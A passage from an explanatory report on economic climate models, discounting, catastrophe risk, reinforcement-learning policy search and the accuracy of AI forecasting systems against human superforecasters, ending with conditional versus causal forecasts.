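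At 1.4% a year this is about $249 billion, and at 4.5% it is about $12 billion. A government using the lower rate could justify spending twenty times as much to prevent the same damage. The 1.4% comes from the Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, and 4.5% is the near-term rate in DICE-2023. (The DICE rate falls over time, so a loss a century away counts for somewhat more than $12 billion in the model.)

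Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, traces the disagreement to a standard formula:

r = δ + η × g

δ is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later, and g is the growth of consumption per person. Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, with η at 1 and g at 1.3%. In 2008 Nordhaus chose a δ of 1.5% and an η of 2 to match market data, which gives about 5.5% if consumption grows by 2% a year. Stern's social cost of carbon came out above $200 a tonne and Nordhaus's at around $20 or less. With the other's assumptions, each would have moved towards the other's answer.

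People on Stern's side argue that a person's welfare should not count for less because they are born later. The other side replies that a discount rate far below market returns would lead governments to pass up investments that could leave later generations richer. Pindyck regards δ as a policy choice on which economists have little authority. That seems right, and it applies to η as well. A faster computer may improve the forecast of g, but δ and η express how much a society cares about later people and poorer people, so a modeller has to supply them before the program can run.

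Some of the judgement in the discount rate is harder to spot. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a risk-free return of 2% and add half of a 5% risk premium, because they assume climate investments partly share the risks of the wider economy. The premium makes up 2.5 percentage points of the resulting 4.5% rate, and they acknowledge that the evidence for its size is thin. If cutting emissions helps most when the economy does badly, as insurance does, the adjustment should be zero or negative.

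At constant discount rates, DICE-2023 puts the social cost of carbon for 2020 at $32 at 5%, $87 at 3%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022) used a different model, GIVE, and estimated $185 with a near-term rate of 2%. The two models therefore give similar estimates at similar discount rates. But GIVE's 5–95% range was $44 to $413, so considerable uncertainty remains about the climate and the damage.

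### Damage that nobody has measured

Pindyck's other main argument is that neither theory nor data supports the shape of the damage function, and that modellers choose its coefficients to fit common wisdom about 2 to 4 °C of warming. Some of that wisdom is circular, because Nordhaus cited an IPCC range for losses at 4 °C that the IPCC had taken from a survey of models like his. Weather records can't supply the missing evidence, because they cover small fluctuations over short periods rather than decades at 5 °C above today's climate.

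Heat may also slow economic growth instead of just reducing each year's output, and Pindyck cites a study of 136 countries that supports this. Because the effect of slower growth accumulates, an economy that grows at 1.9% a year instead of 2% is about 9% smaller after a century than it would otherwise have been, compared with 3% smaller after a one-off 3% loss.

Barrage and Nordhaus concede part of this. Their damage coefficient is almost twice the one in the 2016 version, and they warn against using the equation above 4 °C. They also tried an alternative with damage of 9% of output at 3 °C, which raised the social cost of carbon to $124. They defend their approach by arguing that a simple model can clarify the trade-off between consumption now and later without copying the world exactly.

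Other modellers give the uncertain coefficients a spread of probabilities and run the model thousands of times. Pindyck replies that these probabilities are guesses too. He found that three plausible distributions for future warming, all with the same mean and variance, implied very different amounts that society should pay to avoid it. He would rather ask experts for plausible catastrophes and their rough probabilities, as analysts did for nuclear war, and then calculate the benefit of preventing them. That method still needs a discount rate, and its main advantage is that everyone can see the guesses. Despite the uncertainty, he supports a carbon tax as insurance.

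His verdict that the models are "close to useless" is too harsh when an agency is comparing the costs of two routes to the same temperature, since the damage is then roughly equal for both. The verdict is fair for a single dollar figure and for any result that depends on a very hot world.

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that extreme outcomes could matter more than the discount rate. His argument needs a fat-tailed distribution, one in which the probability of extremes shrinks more slowly than exponentially. Climate feedbacks can produce one. If f is the strength of the feedbacks, doubling CO2 eventually warms the planet by

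S = 1.2 / (1 − f)

An f of 0.6 gives 3 °C, 0.8 gives 6 °C and 0.9 gives 12 °C, so modest uncertainty about f leaves a long tail of very high warming. Drawing on the IPCC's 2007 report, Weitzman put the chance of more than 10 °C at about 5% and of more than 20 °C at about 1%, and called these estimates unbelievably crude. In 2021 the IPCC judged it very likely that S lies between 2 and 5 °C, so his figures now look much too high, though the argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

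The other ingredient is a welfare formula in which losses grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simplified version. Let the probability of ending up at a very low consumption level c be proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

k + 2 − η > 0

It is finite with k = 1.5 and η = 2.5 but infinite with k = 1 and η = 3.5, in which case ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. Weitzman avoided this by putting a very large but finite value on the survival of civilisation, but the answer then depends heavily on that value.

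Nordhaus objected that the formula, taken literally, would have the world spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however tiny the chance of impact, which no society would do. He argued that fat tails make the expected loss infinite only if η is also high. He also objected that the theorem contains no policies, and that a disaster nobody can prevent gives no reason to choose one policy over another. Finally, he argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper limit on S, and that historical collapses in consumption have not been frequent and deep enough to make the expected loss infinite. The argument from historical consumption is the weakest for existential risk, because economic records come only from societies with survivors.

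Weitzman (2011) replied that the debate had centred on technicalities and that he was far more committed to the basic ideas. He and Nordhaus were fairly close on those, since Nordhaus agreed that rare events can dominate a decision. Nordhaus also suggested a way to check whether they do, using building rules near an earthquake fault as an example. Planners work out the safe distance for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then for the worst in 1,000 and 10,000 years. If the distance levels off, they can ignore the rarer events. If it keeps growing, the choice depends on probabilities that nobody knows.

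### What machine learning adds

DICE already runs in seconds, so speed matters more for reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. In the simplest version, the program acts as a single planner for the whole world. It reads the state of a simulated world and picks an emissions cut, the simulator moves forward a year, and the program receives a score. Over many runs, it shifts towards choices that scored well. Unlike DICE's solver, which produces one fixed timetable, the trained program can react to events, including random shocks.

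Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, see this as a way to explore more policies with fewer simplifying assumptions. They point out that using a single planner assumes the whole world shares one goal. Other projects, such as RICE-N, train a separate program for each region and have the programs negotiate. In either case, the policy can be no more valid than the simulator used to find it.

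Such training often takes about ten million simulated steps. CICERO-SCM, a simple climate model that handles 40 gases and pollutants, takes about 0.4 seconds per step, or 46 days in total. Lassen, Agriesti and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Surrogates for Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore trained a neural network to imitate it, using 20,000 emission paths. The network's typical error was about 0.0004 °C. It ran about 1,000 times faster than CICERO-SCM, which made each training step more than 100 times faster. The error is measured against CICERO-SCM with fixed settings, so the network doesn't reduce the uncertainty about how sensitive the real climate is.

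Some of the technical settings in their experiment are also value judgements. The program discounts its score by a factor of 0.999 a year, a discount rate of 0.1%, which is close to Stern's δ. But the simulation stops in 2050 and counts only 15 further years of damage, so it ignores everything after 2065. Damage rises with the fourth power of warming, so doubling the warming multiplies the damage by 16, compared with 4 in DICE. Lassen and colleagues built a deliberately simplified test bed and do not offer policy advice, but anyone judging a similar system should look for these choices.

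Reinforcement learning can also pursue several goals without first combining them into one number. Biswas, Osika and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Equity of Climate Policies using Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, built the JUSTICE model from the economics of RICE50+ and a better climate component. Twelve regional programs choose savings and emissions cuts every year from 2015 to 2300. They share two scores, which reward low global temperature and high world output after climate damage and mitigation costs. Training with 100 weightings of these scores left 22 policies that no other policy in the set beat on both.

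A minister can learn more from such a menu of policies than from a single optimal policy, because it shows how much economic output would be lost for each bit of cooling. Biswas and colleagues also report that one compromise policy did slightly better than the RICE50+ solution on both goals. The margin is small, and the two models calculate temperature differently, so this is weak evidence that the policy is better.

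Fairness was not one of the goals, but the team measured afterwards how evenly emissions were spread across the 12 regions. The compromise policy had the most even spread on average. However, equal emissions are a poor measure of fairness if one region has ten times the people of another, or if a poor region emits little because it stays poor. Biswas and colleagues say that designing for fairness would require a separate score based on who bears the damage and the costs.

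### How an optimiser exploits errors

An optimiser looks for the policy with the highest score in the model, and a policy can score highly because it is good or because the model overestimates it. Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good, but the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount, typically 1% of output. The top-scoring policy will appear better than average by about 3% of output, entirely because of error, and this false advantage grows as the optimiser searches more policies.

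Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because an optimiser can exploit them. Some learned climate models wrongly predict that parts of the land will cool when the sea warms. A planner rewarded for keeping land cool in such a model could learn to let the oceans heat up.

Something similar can happen without machine learning. When Barrage and Nordhaus imposed a limit of 1.5 °C, their model allowed emissions controls to tighten only gradually, so the main way left to meet the target was to shrink the economy. The social cost of carbon jumped to $3,557 a tonne. They recognised that the run made no practical sense and called the target infeasible within the model. Such a result would be easier to miss in a more complicated simulator.

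Lassen and colleagues trained the network on yearly changes in emissions growth of up to 7.5%. The programs could cause changes of at most 5%, so the search stayed within the network's training range. To check the network, they also replayed 1,000 emission paths from the training through the real CICERO-SCM. The temperatures matched closely, and the two models ranked the paths in almost the same order. In a small case with four identical countries, training on the network produced the same policy as training on the real model.

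They report no case of a program exploiting the network. However, a good average over 1,000 paths could hide one large error, and the winning policy is the most likely place to find it. An agency should rerun that policy, preferably in a model with a different design, and find out how it achieves its score. Rerunning it in a better climate model would not reveal a mistake in the damage function.

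### Optimal or robust

Analysts use robust decision-making, a method developed at RAND, to find a policy that performs acceptably under many sets of assumptions, rather than the best policy for one set. They test each candidate policy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and note where it fails. They then look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to address it, and test it again.

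An invented example shows the difference. The figures are total costs, for mitigation and damage together, as a percentage of output.

| Policy | Mild damage | Medium damage | Severe damage | Furthest from the best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cuts | 1 | 4 | 15 | 9 points |
| Moderate cuts | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 points |
| Strong cuts | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 points |

If the probabilities of mild, medium and severe damage are 70%, 25% and 5%, weak cuts have the lowest expected cost, at 2.45% against 2.55% for moderate cuts. If the chance of severe damage is instead 10% and that of mild damage 65%, moderate cuts have the lowest expected cost, at 2.85% against 3.15% for weak cuts. The best choice therefore depends on a probability that nobody can measure to within five percentage points. A robust analysis would favour moderate cuts in both cases, because they are never more than 2 points worse than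 the best choice. It also lets experts answer an easier question: whether the chance of severe damage is above or below about 6%, where the two policies have the same expected cost.

People using this approach still have to decide which cases to include and what counts as acceptable, and one absurd worst case can determine the result, as with Nordhaus's asteroid. The advantage of the approach is that people may be able to agree on a policy without settling their disagreement about the assumptions. If a policy does acceptably at discount rates of both 1.4% and 4.5%, supporters of either rate can accept it. The DICE results come close to this for the 2 °C limit. The limit passes the cost-benefit test at a 2% discount rate or with the higher damage function, and under the standard assumptions it falls short of the optimum by less than 0.2%. Those runs assume worldwide action from 2025, which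 did not happen, so the limit would now cost more.

Optimisation suits problems where the model has a good record, the probabilities are known and mistakes can be corrected. Finding the cheapest mix of power stations for a fixed emissions cap is a reasonable example. Robust methods work better for choices that are irreversible and deeply uncertain, such as how much warming to risk. The two also work well together. An optimiser or a reinforcement-learning program can propose candidate policies, as JUSTICE did with its 22, and fast stand-in models make it practical to test each one in thousands of cases.

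Robust plans often specify conditions for changing course. A government might start with moderate emissions cuts and commit to raising its carbon price if clean technology becomes cheap sooner than expected, or if a major trading partner adopts a similar tax by 2030.

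## Forecasting near-term events with AI

A government that plans to raise its carbon price if a trading partner adopts a similar tax needs to know how likely that tax is. Climate models and integrated assessment models can't estimate this. Officials used to rely on a specialist's opinion or pay for a panel of skilled forecasters. By mid-2026, AI systems could forecast such events about as accurately as the best human forecasters, at least on questions whose answers would be known within a few months.

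### Writing and scoring a question

A usable forecasting question names an event, a deadline and a source that will settle the answer. A forecast on whether a trading partner will "get serious about emissions" can't be scored, because two people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives an example of a usable question from ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters had to say whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December 2025 than its 30-day average over most of the previous year, as counted by the conflict database ACLED. Whoever writes a question about a carbon tax would have to specify whether a tax that exempts farming counts, and whether the deadline applies to the vote or to the first payment.

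The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. The table shows three invented forecasters answering the same three questions.

| Forecaster | Treaty ratified (happened) | Riots increased (did not happen) | Tax passed (happened) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
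| Careful | 90% | 20% | 60% | 0.07 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 1% | 5% | 0.30 |

The overconfident forecaster was almost exactly right twice, but one confident mistake made the total worse than a coin-flipper's.

The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is t, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

(p − t)² + t × (1 − t)

The expected score is lowest when the forecast p equals the true probability t. The part t × (1 − t) is due to chance, and skill cannot reduce it. It is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance, so a low score may only mean that the questions were easy.

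Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. It matters most when a probability triggers an action. Suppose moving emergency food to a border region costs $2 million and would save $10 million if fighting broke out. Moving it saves money on average whenever the chance of fighting is above 20%. If an adviser says 15% in situations where fighting breaks out 25% of the time, the food will stay in the warehouse when it should be moved.

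However, well-calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. In the spring 2026 tournament of the forecasting platform Metaculus, 67% of the yes-or-no questions ended in No. Someone who answered 33% every time would have been perfectly calibrated overall, with a Brier score of 0.22, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration can also vary by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowd's probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

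Most of these tests measure AI against superforecasters, who are usually generalists with a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in scored tournaments. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and subject experts together to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 near-term questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

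### From question to probability

Most AI forecasters are large language models with other software built around them. Two well-documented ones are Cassi, built by Cassi AI, and the AIA Forecaster, built by the investment firm Bridgewater. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) outlines how Cassi works, and *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes Bridgewater's system in detail.

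Cassi begins by splitting the question into sub-questions and search queries. For the carbon tax, these might cover whether the governing coalition has the votes and how often similar bills have passed. It then retrieves recent documents and discards old or irrelevant ones. Bridgewater's system searches step by step, choosing each query based on the results of earlier ones. On ForecastBench questions, its Brier score improved from 0.123 without any search to 0.117 with three queries written in advance, and to 0.114 with step-by-step searching.

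Machines have a large advantage in forecasting near-term events. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He retracted that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. A model can do research in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week.

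Next, several copies of the model each produce a forecast. For example, with the standard prompt that Metaculus uses for its own bots, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each possible answer. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. A single run is unreliable because it may miss an important article or start from the wrong base rate (how often similar events have happened before), and sometimes the model produces an odd answer.

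Averaging removes part of this error. Suppose that n forecasts each have the same typical error, and that the errors have a correlation of r. The average then has a squared error of

r + (1 − r) / n

relative to a single forecast. With r = 0.5, ten forecasts cut the squared error to 0.55 of what it was, and 274 forecasts cut it only to 0.50. Copies of one model reading the same news share many of their mistakes, so adding more copies soon stops helping. For this reason Cassi used two different models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, in the version that Bastani and colleagues describe.

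The system then has to combine the forecasts into one. Alur and colleagues first had a language model read all of them and choose a final number, but this was clearly less accurate than a plain average because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a "supervisor" that looks for points where the forecasts disagree and searches for facts that would settle them before giving a probability. For example, if one forecast is based on a coalition having 52 votes and another on it having 49, the supervisor can look up the number.

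The last step is a statistical correction. Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, saying 60% when the evidence supports 85%. Their remedy, called Platt scaling, stretches the forecasts away from 50%. In its simplest form it raises the odds to a power a:

new odds = (p / (1 − p))^a

With a = 1.5, a forecast of 80% (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 89% (8 to 1), and 20% becomes 11%. The developer chooses a from past forecasts whose outcomes are known. In a synthesis of its own research, Metaculus reports that such a correction improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. Cassi's developers leave it out because they find that current models are already well calibrated. It seems sensible to recheck calibration with each new model, since correcting forecasts that are no longer too close to 50% would make them overconfident.

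If a question also appears on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, Cassi then compares its forecast with the market price, which serves as a probability. If the two are far apart, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This review improved the Brier score by almost 0.01, more than half of superforecasters' 0.017 lead over the best AI systems at the time.

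### Level with the best people

ForecastBench gives AI systems about 500 new questions every two weeks. A program generates half of them from statistics such as share prices, inflation and conflict counts, and the other half come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters' median forecast (lower is better). Bastani and colleagues projected that AI would match the superforecasters in about November 2026.

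AI systems likely matched superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for Cassi was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. The values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were 0.14 to 0.16, which would also be unsurprising if those systems were slightly worse than the superforecasters. Cassi ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

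Metaculus runs a more direct comparison called FutureEval. Ten professional forecasters, whom it picks for their record on the platform, answer the same questions as the bots during the same season. They have three days for each question and can discuss it with one another, while Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on other questions. If an event happens, the bot team's score on a yes-or-no question is

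100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better. For example, the bots would score −20 if they gave a 41% chance to something that happened and the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
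| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The forecasting bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, then almost caught up. Better models explain part of the change, but the software around them also improved. In spring 2025, a Metaculus bot that used a single fixed prompt came second out of 96. A year later, the best bot of this kind came 18th out of 173, even though it ran a newer model.

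Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives a p-value of 0.935 for the last gap. For a gap of 0.26, that p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could still have a real advantage of a few points. Individual professionals did better than individual bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

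A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the best bots of 2024. This may be because the extra bots are weaker than the first ten, while, under the formula for averaging, going from ten forecasts to 274 removes very little more error. An office that buys forecasts from several suppliers should combine only a few good ones.

In a less controlled contest, the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, Preseen's system came third behind two people. Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, called this result a statistical tie. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still under way, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

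### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but its objections are specific enough to check.

The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating account for much of their accuracy. No 2026 system has answered the same questions, so the institute compares them by adjusting each score for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. A forecaster who scores 0.09 where the market scored 0.12 gets −0.03, and ranks above one who scores 0.08 where the market scored 0.07.

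The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that this bridge gets weaker with time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published any results by early December. FutureEval avoids most of this problem because it uses current professional forecasters, who can talk to one another and answer the same questions as the bots. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus's statement that professionals led "by a large margin", which was true of the seasons up to mid-2025 but is out of date given the 2026 results. Some comparisons have also given people an advantage. A reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 results pointed out that they compared a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters.

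Another objection is that AI developers get many attempts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who expected some entry to beat the human score by chance eventually. ForecastBench had tested more than 500 entries by August 2026, and the top scorer among 500 equally good forecasters will look better than it is. The same happens to the top-scoring policy in an optimiser's search. This is a good reason to distrust a narrow first place on ForecastBench. The objection is much weaker for FutureEval, because Metaculus chooses the ten bots on one set of questions and scores them against the professionals on another, so a bot that was merely lucky would lose its advantage.

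Good Judgment also argues that questions about data series favour machines, which can look up thousands of past values. Some market questions are of this kind, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The scores are partly consistent with this argument. In spring 2026 the FutureEval bots outscored the professionals on questions with a numerical answer (+3.47) but scored lower on yes-or-no questions (−2.51) and multiple choice (−5.02), although Metaculus warns that these samples are small. This limits where a planning office can use the machines but is no reason to dismiss them, since much of what it wants to monitor, from coal imports to riots, is a data series.

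The most serious objection is that a system may only be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5's answers correlated with those prices at 0.994, and 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures how much forecasters improve on the market price they are given. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by copying the price. None beat it convincingly after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, ForecastBench's own test models, which have no access to news, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9.

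Two entries came close to beating the market price. After the adjustment for difficulty, Cassi was ahead of the market by 0.022, and the superforecasters were ahead of it by 0.017. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% looked about right. Copying the price can't fully explain Cassi's rank, because a pure copy would not have come out ahead. But Cassi may depend on having a price to start from, and most questions that matter to a ministry have no market.

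Tests in which the system cannot see a market price are therefore more informative. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 76 market questions from ForecastBench and blocked it from the main prediction markets' websites. It scored 0.085 (lower is better), compared with 0.096 for the market price and 0.116 for a language model that had neither search nor the price. On 1,610 harder forecasts about politics, economics and technology, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. The scores are less trustworthy because the questions were about past events, but they suggest that a good system can forecast without seeing a market price and may still be less accurate than a market with many active traders.

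*Not So Fast* also describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. Its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100% and the market was in the low 90s, while the AI's estimate fell below 90% before coming into line with the others. The Federal Reserve then cut rates. One meeting is weak evidence, but a system that follows the market will also repeat its overreactions.

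The results support treating the best AI systems as equal to top human forecasters on short-range, clearly worded questions. The evidence is weakest for political questions that have little data and no market. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, goes a little further, saying that these systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions but are still weaker on "what if" questions, which matter more for choosing a policy.

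### What an office can do with cheap forecasts

Price affects which forecasts are practical more than small differences in accuracy do. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, the makers of the top 15 bots spent about $1.40 a question. At that rate, updating 300 questions would cost $420 each time, or about $22,000 a year for weekly updates and $153,000 for daily ones. To save money, an office could update the 30 most urgent questions daily and the rest weekly.

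With so many questions, an office can monitor the parts of a development instead of the whole. It could split the carbon tax into a dozen questions with near deadlines: whether the bill leaves committee by March, whether the finance minister is still in office in June, whether a court agrees to hear a challenge. For conflict, the office could ask ForecastBench's riot question for 40 countries and send analysts to the five where the probability rises fastest. Early indicators also partly solve the feedback problem in climate policy, because the office will know by the summer whether its forecasts about this year's coal permits and votes were accurate. But a good record on those questions doesn't show that the same system can forecast decades ahead.

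A daily forecast will move even when nothing has happened, because single runs vary. Before setting an alarm, the office should run the same question ten times on the same day. If the answers range from 22% to 28%, a move from 24% to 27% is not meaningful, and the alarm should be set to go off only for larger moves. When it does go off, someone should read the system's reasons and sources. As de Neufville points out, decision-makers can do little with a probability alone, and also need to know why the event is likely and what would make it less likely.

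Reading the reasons also catches crude errors. Bot makers told Metaculus that their systems sometimes treated an open question as already settled and gave a nearly certain answer. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because it mixed up units. Many developers therefore keep their forecasts within a range, such as 3% to 97%. This barely lowers the score when the forecast is right and limits the loss when the system has misread the question. But a 3% minimum is far too high for rare disasters, such as an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance.

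### Checking a supplier's record

Suppliers often advertise tests on questions whose answers are already known, because such tests are quick and can cover thousands of questions. The developer tells the model to act as if it were, say, July 2024. But the model may have read about the outcome during training, and telling it to forget doesn't work. Metaculus cites a study that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes.

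Search results can also leak the answer. Alur and colleagues give the example of a question about whether Alphabet's share price would reach $190 by December 2024. A harmless query about Google's share price may bring up an article updated after the event, even if the search tool is set to exclude later articles. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results contained such leaks. In a sample of 502 results they checked by hand, their automatic detector caught 16 leaks and missed nine.

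Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. On the original ForecastBench questions, Bridgewater's system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110. If a forecaster with a score of 0.1110 learned the answers to 3% of the questions, its score would improve to about 0.1077. Alur and colleagues concluded from their checks that leaks did not explain their result. In their live test on 64 open markets, the system did about as well as the market, but they say 64 is too few to tell which is better.

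An office choosing a supplier can work through these steps:

1. Ask for forecasts with a date stamp from before the outcome, preferably from a public contest such as ForecastBench or FutureEval. Treat tests on settled questions as a developer's tool, useful for improving a system but not for proving how good it is.

2. Ask for all the forecasts, including those from entries and versions that the supplier has since dropped. A company that ran 20 versions and shows the best one is showing some luck.

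3. Compare the scores with simple alternatives on the same questions. These should include the base rate, the assumption that nothing changes and, where one exists, the market price on the day of the forecast. A Brier score of 0.10 is poor if the base rate alone would have earned 0.08.

4. Find out whether the system saw a market price or another crowd's forecast. If it did, ask for results without one.

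5. Check the calibration by grouping the forecasts. If the supplier said 80% on 50 separate occasions, about 40 of the events should have happened, and anything from 35 to 45 is within ordinary luck. Thirty would be a warning.

6. Look at the number of questions before believing a small lead. In the spring FutureEval, 99 questions gave a margin of error of about 3.6 points. Confirming a lead of 1.25 points would have taken more than 800. Ten questions about the same election count for much less than ten separate ones, because one surprise can settle them all.

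7. Run a trial on the office's own subjects. Write 100 to 200 questions that will resolve within three months, have the supplier and the office's own analysts answer them on the same day, and keep each side's answers hidden from the other. Include plenty of questions that no market covers.

The office needs to repeat the trial after a major change to the system, because a supplier can replace the underlying model overnight, and the old record doesn't measure the new model's accuracy. The office can also check the system continuously at no extra cost by adding up the probabilities it gave for all the questions due in a given month. If they sum to 60 and 85 of the events happen, the system is probably underestimating the likelihood of change, and the office will know within weeks.

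## Forecasting what a policy would cause, and estimating rare catastrophes

AI systems now forecast ordinary events a few months ahead about as well as the best human forecasters. A government considering a carbon tax also needs to know what the tax would change, how the world may look in 25 years, and how likely an unprecedented disaster is. Accurate forecasts of this year's votes and coal permits are weak evidence that a system can answer any of these questions well.

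Part of the reason is that feedback on long-range forecasts is slow. Habits that work on short questions may also mislead on long ones. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* gives the example of assuming that things will change more slowly than you think, which is a good rule for forecasting next month but possibly a bad one for the next 30 years.

Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Forecasting Ability of LLMs Depends on What We're Asking*, found that language models' accuracy also changed sharply with the topic and wording of the question. In *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, expert forecasters examined AI systems' reasoning and found that the systems' main strategic mistakes were misjudging political and business leaders' incentives and whether those leaders would follow through on their plans. That is a serious weakness for forecasting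 climate policy, which consists largely of announced plans.

### What goes with a tax, and what the tax does

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that some other event happens. A causal forecast is the change in an outcome that an action would cause. The two can differ widely even if the conditional forecast is correct.

Suppose the economy is strong in half of all years and weak in the other half. Parliament passes a carbon tax in 80% of strong years and 20% of weak ones, because voters accept new taxes more easily in good times. Growth follows a strong year with probability 0.8 and a weak year with probability 0.3, whether or not there is a tax. In 1,000 such years, the results would look like this:

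| Economy | Taxed years | Of these, growth follows | Untaxed years | Of these, growth follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Weak | 100 | 30 | 400 | 120 |
| All years | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 200 (40%) |

A perfect conditional forecaster would give growth a 70% chance with the tax and 40% without it. A finance minister could easily conclude that the tax adds 30 percentage points, although it does nothing. To get the causal answer, the forecaster has to keep the mix of strong and weak years the same in both cases:

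0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

The chance of growth is 55% with the tax and 55% without it.

The difference between two conditional forecasts can mislead people about what a policy would cause. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a law pausing the training of the most advanced AI models in the United States. Claude put the chance of an AI-caused event with more than $1 billion of damage at 62% if the law passed by the end of 2026, and at 8% if it did not. It gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing, on the grounds that only a severe shock could make Congress act within weeks, and such a shock would probably involve the damage. This reasoning is sensible, and it does not imply that a pause would cause disasters. But a policymaker who saw only the two percentages might think a pause would make disaster about eight times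 as likely.

One remedy is to forecast the outcome separately for each combination of background conditions, then average the forecasts as in the calculation above. Alexander, who discussed this with experts at the Forecasting Research Institute, notes that ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations. No human panel would work through them all, but makers of top bots spent $1.40 a question in 2025, and at that rate an AI system could do it for about $1,400. At least one company tries something similar, but Alexander knows of no study of how well it works. The method fails if the list leaves out something that affects both the policy and the outcome, like the shock in the AI example. It also fails if the forecaster holds fixed something the policy would change, such as the price of petrol under a carbon tax.

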